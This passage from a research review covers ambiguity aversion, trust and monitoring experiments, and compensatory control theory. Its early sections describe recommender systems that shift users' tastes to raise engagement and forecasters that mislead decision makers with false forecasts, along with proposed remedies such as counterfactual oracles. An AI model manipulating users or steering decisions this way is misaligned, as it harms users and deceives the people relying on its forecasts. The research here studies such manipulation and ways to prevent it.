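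The incentive Russell describes is plausible. If a user is equally likely to want sports or music and the system can show only one item, it gets a click half the time. If the user comes to want only sports, it gets a click every time. However, maximizing clicks is different from maximizing predictive accuracy, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the system no clicks.

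Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes adapt to what they expect to see. The researchers designed users with certain tastes to choose less randomly, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement moved most users toward one such set of tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. The latter also shifted users' tastes, but less.

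Carroll and colleagues then measured how well the chosen items would have suited users' original tastes. The long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Penalizing the long-term recommender for unwanted shifts raised its score to 6.21 but reduced engagement to 5.28. They acknowledge that they chose a setting where manipulation would benefit the recommender, and that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

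More recent field experiments show that recommenders can have lasting effects, but not that they make people more predictable. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly selected users videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos, which the algorithm then served. On this account, the system got better at predicting users by learning more about them, whereas Russell claims that it changes them.

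Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, provide better evidence of changes in users themselves. They randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

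These shifts do not show that users became easier to predict, since someone's views can change without their clicks becoming more regular. The algorithm also did not significantly affect partisanship or hostility between parties, which is some evidence against the link Russell draws to extreme views.

A direct test would offer users the same random selection of items before and after months on a feed and check whether their choices had become less varied than those of a control group. A positive result would not show whether the system had learned to narrow users' choices because doing so raised its score, or had narrowed them as a side effect. Researchers outside the platforms would struggle to run such a test. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that company policies and short observation periods limit field studies, while simulations depend on their assumptions.

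### Remedies and their costs

One way to remove the incentive is to score only forecasts that cannot affect the outcome, as Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In their "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from people, and an automated system later scores that answer against what happened. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

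If 1 percent of answers stay hidden, the oracle gets feedback on only those answers. Its forecasts can also be wrong once people read them. If the store would have a 60 percent chance of running out without an announcement, the oracle reports 60 percent even if publishing that figure would start a rush. This is an advantage for warnings, because people want to know about a disaster that will happen unless they act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only within the model the system uses for planning, so users always see the real answers.

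Another remedy is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

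Conditional forecasts still let a forecaster steer the decision. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and another has a 25 percent chance. If the forecaster falsely puts the first action's chance at 20 percent, the decision maker picks the second. The forecaster's expected logarithmic score then rises from −0.69 to −0.56, because the second action's outcome is easier to predict. The decision maker doesn't take the first action, so the false forecast is never tested.

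Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then helps them all equally, so none gains by steering toward it. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this method prevented manipulation, and it also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

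Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring the estimated gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For the store, this gap is zero at both 50 and 95 percent, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either. Estimating the gap is harder than scoring a single outcome. Multiplying the errors from two independent outcomes under the same forecast gives the squared gap on average, but we can observe only one outcome for a particular bank on a particular day.

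Someone still has to choose among several honest forecasts. With retraining, the starting point determines which one is chosen. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of answers instead of letting the predictor choose one, but a set that includes both 10 and 90 percent gives the bank's customers little guidance.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the choice to separate software with explicit, auditable rules. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version for the effects of its forecasts. They would therefore have to give up some useful feedback, such as comparing versions by their errors after release.

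Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that such training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small but have not measured them in a working system. The result does not cover harm from unintentional errors or from people who misuse accurate forecasts.

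## Uncertainty about other people and the demand for monitoring

Every day, most people's results depend on what others choose, and they rarely know the odds of those choices. Economists call this strategic ambiguity. Unlike the urns used in ambiguity experiments, other people have goals and may behave differently when someone watches or restricts them. They can also react to predictions about them, as bank customers do when they hear a forecast of a bank run. An ambiguity-averse person can respond by choosing something safe, learning more about the other person, or limiting what that person can do.

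### A safe option in a coordination game

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which every player predicts the others correctly and chooses the best response. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, propose an alternative, called equilibrium under ambiguity, for players who do not fully trust their own predictions. Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, tested a version in which a pessimistic player values each option like this:

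V = (1 − δ)·(expected payoff under the player's forecast) + δ·(worst possible payoff)

Here δ measures how much the player doubts the forecast, from 0 (complete confidence) to 1 (no confidence). The forecast can include only choices that would be best for the opponent, given the opponent's own doubts. But because the worst payoff also counts, players favor options that are safe whatever the opponent does.

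In Kelsey and le Roux's game, a row player chooses Top or Bottom while a column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| Bottom | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

Right is the safe option because it pays the column player x in both rows. Suppose x is 200. Middle never pays more than 100, so the column player has no reason to choose it. The row player should then choose Bottom, which pays more than Top against both Left and Right. The column player should foresee this and choose Left, for a payoff of 300.

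A column player with doubts may forecast Bottom and still not choose Left. Left pays nothing if the forecast is wrong, so its value to the player is 300(1 − δ). If δ is one half, that is 150, and the player takes the safe 200 instead. The row player's best response is still Bottom, so the forecast was right and the column player gets 100 less than Left would have paid.

Kelsey and le Roux had 80 subjects in New Delhi and Exeter play the game with six values of x, without telling them the results between rounds. When x was 120, 73 percent of column players chose Right, and when it was 260, 98 percent did. Even when x was 60, 30 percent chose Right, although they could have averaged 75 against either row by randomly picking Left a quarter of the time and Middle the rest.

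Ambiguity aversion isn't needed to explain most of these choices. The row players chose Top and Bottom about equally often, so Left was worth 150 on average. A column player who predicted this correctly would choose Right whenever x was above 150, and a risk-averse one might also choose it at 120. Kelsey and le Roux acknowledge that ruling out risk aversion would require a version of the game with known odds.

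Kelsey and le Roux's subjects also bet on Ellsberg's three-color urn, and their bets were almost uncorrelated with choosing Right. Of the 57 people who preferred the color with known odds when the prizes were equal, 29 switched as soon as its prize fell from 100 to 95. Kelsey and le Roux suggest that people perceive more ambiguity about a stranger than about an urn, since an even split is a natural guess for an urn. The weak correlation could also mean that the safe choices had little to do with ambiguity.

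Other experiments vary the ambiguity directly. In Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), *Granny versus game theorist*, subjects played against a grandmother who knew nothing about economic strategy, a professor of game theory or another student. According to Kelsey and le Roux, subjects found the grandmother a more ambiguous opponent than the game theorist and changed their play as the theory predicts. Kelsey and le Roux also cite an experiment by Di Mauro and Castro in which people contributed more to a shared fund when they did not know the odds of what a computer-simulated partner would contribute.

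Caution can make people more or less generous, depending on the game. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (2007), Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper show that pessimism raises prices when competing firms choose how much to produce, because each firm fears that its rivals will produce a lot and so produces less itself. When firms choose prices instead, pessimism lowers them because each firm fears being undercut.

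### Trusting a stranger

Trust also involves strategic ambiguity. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, had 182 students choose between taking a certain €10 for themselves and a partner, and letting the partner pick the payments. The partner could give them both €15, keep €18 and give the student €10, or keep €22 and give the student €8. The student had to decide without knowing how likely the partner was to pick each option.

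A student who refuses may be averse to ambiguity or may expect a selfish partner. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers asked students to consider a bet that paid €15 if the partner chose a particular one of three possible payments, and to say what known chance of winning €15 would be equally attractive. They asked the same question about bets that paid €15 if the partner chose either of two payments. If a student is neutral about ambiguity, the three answers for single payments add up to 1 and the three for pairs add up to 2, whatever the student believes about the partner. Lower totals show ambiguity aversion.

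The typical student was neutral toward ambiguity, and 54 percent of students trusted their partner. A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion lowered the chance of trusting by 8 percentage points. The same increase in optimism about the partner raised it by up to 26 points, though by less for students who distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events. Ambiguity aversion thus led students to avoid their partners, but the effect was modest, and the students could not investigate their partners first.

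People may also dislike depending on another person for reasons unrelated to the odds. In *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Bohnet and Zeckhauser offered people a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8, and asked for the lowest chance of the $15 that would make the gamble acceptable. A risk-neutral person would say 29 percent. The average answer was 37 percent when chance decided, 32 percent when chance decided and a passive second person was also paid, and 54 percent when the second person decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap between 32 and 54 percent to betrayal aversion, an extra dislike of losing because someone abused one's trust. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern across six countries.

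In principle, ambiguity should not affect these answers, because the lowest chance a subject would accept does not depend on the actual chance. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, object that this holds only for people who consider every possible chance separately, as an expected-utility maximizer would. Subjects name their cutoff before they learn the actual chance, so they may treat the whole procedure as one ambiguous gamble.

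They used their earlier method to compare three kinds of ambiguity in 248 students. One group bet on the hidden mark on a card, another on which snack a partner would choose, and the third on a partner's choice in the trust game. On an index where 0 is neutral and 1 is the most averse, the averages were 0.07 for the card, 0.01 for the snack and −0.05 for the trust game. Only the card average differed significantly from zero. People were less averse to ambiguity about other people than about a card, perhaps because they felt they knew something about how people behave. This is evidence against the assumption that strategic ambiguity, as in the trust game, is especially unpleasant.

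### Do people want to know their counterpart?

Some people would rather not find out what a partner did. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser (2011) let investors take $5 or trust a partner who could return $15 or only $2. When investors would learn their partner's choice, 65 percent trusted. In another version, each investor's payment depended on a random draw from all the partners' choices, so nobody could tell what their own partner had done. Trust rose to 92 percent. The draw came from the same kind of pool and was just as ambiguous, so ambiguity aversion does not explain the increase. In an earlier paper on the effect, *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, they suggest that people were protecting themselves from an unpleasant emotion.

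The partners in these versions did not know that investors might never learn what they had done. When Aimone and Houser told them, the share who betrayed rose from 66 to 85 percent. The average return on trusting therefore fell from $6.38 to $3.91, and only 59 percent of investors still trusted. The possibility of being found out had stopped some partners from betraying, so even someone who does not mind ambiguity has a reason to monitor people.

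*When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2008) provides the closest evidence that ambiguity-averse people pay to know about an opponent. In the experiment, pairs of bidders competed for an imaginary piece of art. Each bidder had a valuation, and the higher bidder won and kept the difference between their valuation and their bid. Bidders knew only their own valuation under one set of rules and both valuations under the other.

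Bidders compete harder when they can see each other's valuations. Suppose one bidder's valuation is 50 and the other's is 49. If both know this, the weaker bidder can offer up to 49, so the stronger one has to bid slightly more and earns at most about 1. If each knows only their own valuation and that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, then in equilibrium each bids halfway between 40 and their own valuation. The stronger bidder then bids 45, wins and earns 5.

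Subjects earned an average of $8.04 without the information and $5.91 with it. Before bidding, they chose the rules they preferred and stated what that preference was worth to them, up to $10. The rules were then assigned at random, and subjects paid the stated amount if they got their choice and received it if they didn't. Jamison and Karlan write that about half chose the fuller information, but their table shows 72 of 105, or 69 percent.

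Subjects who were more averse to ambiguity, which Jamison and Karlan had measured with urns, were more likely to choose the fuller information. In their regression, 50 percent of subjects who weren't ambiguity-averse chose it, compared with 72 percent of the somewhat averse and 88 percent of the most averse. The most averse also valued it at about $4 more than those who weren't averse. Controlling for risk aversion did not change the result. The dollar figures are less reliable than the choices, because if both assignments were equally likely, a subject who named a higher amount would lose as much in one case as they gained in the other.

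The experiment does not isolate a wish to learn about the opponent, because the same rules also revealed the subject's own valuation to the opponent. Subjects may not have realized how much this would hurt them. Those who bid in round numbers also tended to prefer the fuller information, which Jamison and Karlan take as a possible sign that these subjects wanted to avoid hard thinking.

### What a look at the other player is worth

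Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower how much a person would pay to learn about an opponent, as it can with urns. Suppose the column player in Kelsey and le Roux's game could pay to secretly see the row player's choice before responding. An ambiguity-neutral column player thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the row player chooses Bottom, while a maxmin player considers any chance from 30 to 70 percent possible. The table shows the most each would pay, assuming that utility is proportional to the payoff.

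| Payoff of the safe option | Neutral player would pay | Maxmin player would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safe option | 50 | 70 |
| 120 | 60 | 54 |
| 200 | 50 | 30 |
| 260 | 20 | 12 |

Without a safe option, the maxmin player values Left at 90 and the chance to look first at 160. In this case, ambiguity aversion raises the demand for information. A safe payoff of 120 or more reverses the effect, as a known urn did for the agent that could bet only on red. Ambiguity aversion may therefore reduce how much a person values investigating an unfamiliar partner when they can walk away.

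Watching openly has different effects. If there is no safe option and the row player knows that the column player is watching, the row player will choose Top, because the column player's best response is Middle, which pays the row player 300. The column player then gets 100, less than the 150 a neutral player expected without looking. But if the column player has a safe payoff of 120, the best response to Top is Right, which leaves the row player with 50. The row player therefore chooses Bottom, and the column player gets 300. Open monitoring helps the column player in this case because the safe option lets them credibly refuse to play Middle.

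### Contracts and control

A company that distrusts a supplier can write a contract that specifies what each side receives in every situation. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form*, Sujoy Mukerji (1998) argued that ambiguity aversion can make such contracts less attractive. Suppose a contract divides $100 between two firms. To reward each for its own investment, it gives the first firm $80 and the second $20 if one event occurs, and reverses the shares if the other does. If both firms follow the maxmin rule and think each event has a chance of between 30 and 70 percent, each values its share at $38. Together they value the contract at $76, although it pays out $100 whichever event occurs.

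An even split would be worth the full $100 to the firms but would weaken their incentive to invest. They may therefore settle for a simpler contract that leaves more to later negotiation. Or they could merge, since a single owner would receive both shares and face no ambiguity about how the money is divided. Ambiguity aversion could thus lead firms to rely on ownership for control rather than on detailed contracts.

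Control also changes the behavior of the people under it. In the experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), a principal could require a minimum performance from an agent before the agent decided how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of these agents said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the minimum. A low minimum can reduce goodwill without securing much performance, while a high one can secure enough to make up for the loss.

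Principals who follow the maxmin rule and think an agent might do nothing would always impose the minimum, since it raises the worst possible result. But most principals did not impose it, as Falk and Kosfeld (2004) emphasize in *Distrust*, an earlier version of the paper. This suggests that they expected good performance or foresaw the resentment. The experiment did not show whether the principals who imposed a minimum were more ambiguity-averse than the others.

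Few studies directly test whether ambiguity aversion increases the demand for monitoring. Jamison and Karlan's experiment comes closest, but it combined learning about an opponent with being exposed to one. A cleaner test would measure people's attitudes to ambiguity about a partner, as Li, Turmunkh and Wakker did, and then let them pay to see the partner's choice before deciding whether to trust. It would also have to measure their beliefs about the partner, because someone who expects to be cheated has a reason to monitor regardless of their attitude to ambiguity.

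### Uncertain intentions among states

An influential theory in international relations holds that uncertainty about others leads states to seek power. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers want to survive, have weapons that can hurt each other and have no world government to protect them. They can never be certain that another state won't attack, so he concludes that their safest course is to become as powerful as possible. Sebastian Rosato defends the premise about uncertainty in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), arguing that neither a state's domestic politics nor its behavior reliably reveals what it intends now, and that its future intentions are even harder to judge.

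The theory does not strictly need ambiguity aversion. Suppose a state would lose 100 in an attack if it is unarmed and 50 if it is armed, and arming costs 10. A state that minimizes its expected loss will arm if it puts the chance of an attack above 20 percent. Ambiguity aversion matters when the state's best guess is lower. At 5 percent, an ambiguity-neutral state expects to lose 5 unarmed and 12.5 armed, so it does not arm. A maxmin state that cannot rule out a chance as high as 40 percent compares expected losses of 40 unarmed and 30 armed, so it arms.

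The best-known objection is the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978. When one state arms to protect itself, others feel less safe and may arm or attack in response. If arming raises the highest chance of an attack in the example from 40 to 80 percent, the armed state's worst expected loss becomes 50, and even the maxmin state does better unarmed. The column player's safe option gives the same payoff whatever the row player does, but the payoff from military power depends on how other states respond.

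Critics also dispute the claim that states can learn little about each other's intentions. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd argue that a state can reveal peaceful intentions through restraint that an aggressor would be unwilling to show, such as giving up weapons useful mainly for attack. In the example, a maxmin state that could learn whether its rival was hostile would arm only if necessary. Its worst expected loss would fall from 30 to 24, so an inspection that settled the matter would be worth up to 6 to the state. Rosato replies that no available evidence settles it, because a state with hostile plans has good reason to imitate a peaceful one and intentions can change after any inspection.

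Another objection is that states do not fear all powerful neighbors equally. Alexander Wendt, a critic of Mearsheimer's approach, observed that a few North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than hundreds of British ones. American leaders cannot be certain of Britain's future intentions either, but they consider an attack so unlikely that they do not try to overpower Britain. Mearsheimer's conclusion therefore holds only if states take unlikely threats seriously, cannot reliably investigate them, and expect more power to make them safer even after their rivals respond.

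## Lack of control and the human desire for structure

People often face uncertainty about things they can neither investigate nor influence, such as the course of an illness or a round of layoffs. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they lack control look for order elsewhere, for example in religion, government or simple explanations of events. If so, people who dislike uncertainty might change their beliefs instead of their surroundings.

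### The theory

Aaron Kay and his coauthors introduced the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In their best-known experiment, participants wrote about a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none. They rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events in the universe. Participants who had recalled a lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God. The effect did not appear when the questions presented God as a creator instead. The researchers asked for pleasant events so that a bad mood could not explain the result.

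Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, distinguish four ways of responding to a loss of control. Someone who has lost a job might apply for more jobs, trust the government to help, or hold on to the belief that hard work pays off. They might also start to prefer simplicity, clarity and consistency in areas unrelated to work, such as a strict social hierarchy. Landau and colleagues added this last response to compensatory control theory, and it is the most surprising of the four because it does nothing to help the person find a job.

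Noordewier and Rutjens (2020) explain in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control* that, in the theory, control matters mainly because it supports the belief that the world is not random, so any other source of order can replace it. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe this belief as a foundation from which people can regain control and pursue their goals, so it might eventually lead to action.

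### Patterns in noise

*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments in which people who lacked control saw patterns that did not exist. In some experiments, participants tried to work out which symbols fit a hidden rule. One group received random feedback, so nothing they did improved their results, and the other group received no feedback. In other experiments, participants recalled an event in which they had or lacked control.

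After random feedback, participants scored higher on a questionnaire about their need for structure (44.9 compared with 38.2). In another experiment, participants looked for images in ten pictures of random dots. Those who had recalled a threatening event they couldn't control reported 2.92 images on average, and those who had recalled one they could control reported 0.92. The first group also saw more signs of conspiracy in ambiguous stories.

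Another experiment tested investment decisions. Participants read 16 positive and 8 negative statements about one company, and 8 positive and 4 negative statements about another. The proportions were the same, but only 25 percent of participants chose the second company after reading that the stock market was volatile, compared with 58 percent after reading that it was stable. Participants who read that the market was volatile also remembered an average of 5.0 negative statements about the second company, one more than they had seen.

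Most of the experiments had only 25 to 50 participants. Whitson and Galinsky argued that this was acceptable because only a large effect can reach statistical significance in a small sample. But for the same reason, small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The p-values for the ten main comparisons were all between 0.02 and 0.09. If a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 level, its p-value should be below 0.01 more than half the time. None of the ten was that low, which suggests that the effect was weaker than it looked.

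### Failed replications

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments to test whether threats to control increase magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other agents. Overall, they found no effect, and their statistical analysis favored the absence of one. Most of the experiments changed either the method of reducing control or the outcome measured, so they were not exact replications of earlier work.

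Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay himself, then repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They published their analysis plan in advance. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018) reports that recalling a lack of control did not strengthen belief in a controlling God in either country. In the Netherlands, average belief on a seven-point scale was 2.55 after recalling a lack of control and 2.76 after recalling control. In the United States, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The original experiment had only about nine people per group, which gave it at best a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated by later reviews.

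This failure does not necessarily refute the theory, because the recall task did not make people feel less in control of their lives. Many participants remembered pleasant surprises, such as a neighbor who quietly paid for dinner. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the task in an experiment with 506 people. The table shows how recalling a lack of control differed from recalling control in each version.

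| Event that participants recalled | Felt less control over life in general | Felt more negative emotions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any event | Yes | Yes |
| Unpleasant event | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasant event | No | No |

The versions that reduced people's sense of control also worsened their mood, which could explain some of the effects. The version that avoided this problem did not reduce people's sense of control. An earlier pair of experiments, *Lacking Control* (2011), also suggests that mood matters. People who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, while people who lacked it in a good situation saw fewer than people with full control.

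Reviews of the wider literature have mixed results. Landau and colleagues (2015) combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between threats to control and the search for structure. Van Elk and Lodder reanalyzed the same studies and found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 0.19. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) found no significant effect across published and unpublished studies.

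Real losses of control may have stronger effects than remembered ones. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (2022), Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt found that belief in conspiracies rose among people on the losing side of a referendum. Tornado victims became more likely to believe in conspiracies about the weather, and changes in their sense of control predicted changes in these beliefs. But losing a vote or a home also affects people in many other ways.

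### Evidence that people want more structure

The best remaining experimental evidence concerns what people say they want. Ma, Savani and colleagues (2023), in *The Mutual Constitution of Culture and Psyche*, asked 190 Americans to write about a time when they had either complete control or none, then to rate statements such as "Right now, I would hate to be in unpredictable situations". The group that recalled having no control wanted more structure, by 0.64 standard deviations. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and the difference remained after they adjusted for mood and feelings of power. However, the study had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because recalling full control made people more relaxed about uncertainty. The statements also resembled what the no-control group had just described.

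Evidence that the desire for structure affects behavior is weaker. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, 126 participants in Singapore judged how other players divided points. They could give up some of their own points to punish selfish players or reward generous ones. Participants who had received random feedback did so in an average of 8.8 of 20 rounds, compared with 6.7 for the others. Ma and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean, and the variance was five to six times the mean. An ordinary comparison of the averages gives a p-value of about 0.08.

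Surveys also link a low sense of control to a preference for order. Ma and colleagues found that Chinese employees who felt less in control wanted stricter norms at work. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that American participants who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more strongly in a controlling God, but they did not find this among Dutch participants. These correlations do not show which came first. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that someone who believes God controls events has a reason to feel less in control.

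People who feel they lack control therefore probably want more structure, or at least say they do when asked. There is only poor evidence that briefly reminding people that they lack control makes them see false patterns or adopt new beliefs.

### Knowing, deciding, order and stress

A desire for order is easy to confuse with other reactions to uncertainty. One patient waiting for biopsy results may want them today, while another may care more about choosing the treatment. A third may want the doctor to set out a clear plan, and a fourth may just want to feel less anxious, which is the only one of these needs a sedative would meet.

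People sometimes want information they cannot use. Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that people gave up part of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, although they could not act on it. Chater and Loewenstein (2015), in *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, propose that people gather information because they have a basic drive to make sense of their experience. Their account is theoretical and does not measure the strength of this drive.

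The desire to decide can be measured in money. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about both players' chances, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

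Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found in 17 experiments with 10,825 people that choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to win. The control premium may therefore reflect a preference for making the decision oneself rather than a feeling that choosing brings better luck.

The desire for order varies widely between people. Noordewier and Rutjens asked 161 students how much they liked a clear and structured way of life, then had them describe an event they could not control. Students who wanted more structure rated the lack of control as more important and more unpleasant. Independent readers of their accounts saw no such difference in the events.

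Stress seems to depend on how unpredictable an outcome is. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker and colleagues had participants guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen. Participants received a painful electric shock whenever there was a snake, whatever they had guessed. The odds changed over time, so participants had to keep learning them. Stress was highest when the chance of a shock was near 50 percent, even though a higher chance meant more pain on average. Participants whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also made better predictions.

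The stress in this experiment tracked the uncertainty that would remain even if participants knew the odds. It therefore resembles the penalty in surprise minimization more than it resembles ambiguity aversion.

Intolerance of uncertainty is a lasting tendency to find uncertain situations upsetting, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. It can lead people to seek information or to avoid waiting for it. Ladouceur, Talbot and Dugas (1997) found that people with higher scores wanted more evidence before answering moderately ambiguous problems. Luhmann, Ishida and Hajcak (2011) had people choose between trying immediately for a small reward and waiting for a larger, more probable one. People with higher scores more often chose the immediate option, which shortened their uncertainty but lowered their expected earnings.

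### When people accept vague odds

People are often happy to bet on uncertain events in areas they know well. In *Preference and Belief*, Chip Heath and Amos Tversky (1991) called this the competence hypothesis. They asked people how confident they were in their own judgments, then let them choose between betting on those judgments and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. For example, a football fan who is 70 percent sure that a team will win could bet on the game or on a lottery with a known 70 percent chance.

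People who felt knowledgeable paid a premium to bet on their own judgment, while those who felt ignorant preferred the lottery. If ambiguity aversion alone drove these choices, both groups would prefer the lottery, since nobody knows the exact odds of a football game. Heath and Tversky explained the pattern by credit and blame. An expert who wins can take credit, while a novice who wins seems lucky and one who loses looks foolish.

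If the hypothesis is correct, feeling more competent can make people more willing to act under ambiguity, even if they haven't learned the odds. That feeling can come from real study or from overconfidence. The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the control premium, because people may feel they know their own abilities better than a partner's.

### Feeling more certain without knowing more

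Believing that the world is orderly can make people feel better without making anything more predictable. In *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (2013), Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey report that encouraging people to believe in precognition, the supposed ability to foresee the future, made them feel more in control. They also claim that losing control strengthens this belief, but that is less certain because van Elk and Lodder did not find such an effect.

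A false belief can make a person feel more certain while making events harder for them to predict. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces one bit of uncertainty per toss. Someone who wrongly believes that it will land heads 90 percent of the time expects only 0.47 bits, but their average surprise is 1.74 bits because tails, which they consider unlikely, comes up half the time.

Whitson and Galinsky also found that relief can come from something unrelated to the uncertainty. Participants who recalled a lack of control and then completed a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them saw no more false images than people who had not done the recall task. The experiment was small, but the result fits the idea that people were trying to relieve an unpleasant feeling. Someone with that aim may stop looking for information as soon as the feeling goes away.

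### What the human evidence can say about artificial agents

These findings apply only partly to artificial agents. The experiments depend on memories, moods and a sense of control over one's life, none of which a standard learning algorithm requires. Many agents also cannot benefit from falsely believing that events follow a pattern. A SMiRL agent, for example, would lose reward by wrongly expecting coin tosses to land heads, because the results would surprise it more.

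An agent whose reward depends on its own estimate of its uncertainty is closer to the human case. If a MOPO agent's model is confident but wrong about some region, the uncertainty penalty there is too small, and the agent may enter the region without having learned anything about it. Like a person with a comforting false belief, the agent has a lower estimate of its uncertainty but remains just as ignorant, although it feels no relief.

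The human evidence also gives little reason to expect that a desire for order leads to a desire for power. Of the four responses that Landau and colleagues describe, only rebuilding one's own ability to act resembles taking control. Trusting a government or a controlling God leaves control to someone else. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, stricter norms reduced people's sense of personal control, although they increased the sense that the group could achieve its goals.

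## Ambiguity attitudes and information seeking in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could pick up a human attitude to ambiguity without the feelings that go with it. They learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and developers then adjust them using human judgments of their answers. Either step could teach a model to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

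### Nearly unanimous choices

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put Ellsberg's two-urn questions about red and black to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and collected 100 responses from each model. Every response showed Ellsberg's pattern. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are several generations old.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much the same in open models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. Versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red won a prize of varying size. Most models took the known urn almost every time. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral.

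People are much less uniform. Even in Ellsberg's own case, 38.9 percent of the participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment chose the unknown bag.

But a unanimous choice can reflect a weak preference. A model that valued the known urn at one cent more than the other would still choose it every time. Tak and colleagues also set their models to always give the most probable answer, which can turn a slight leaning into a consistent choice.

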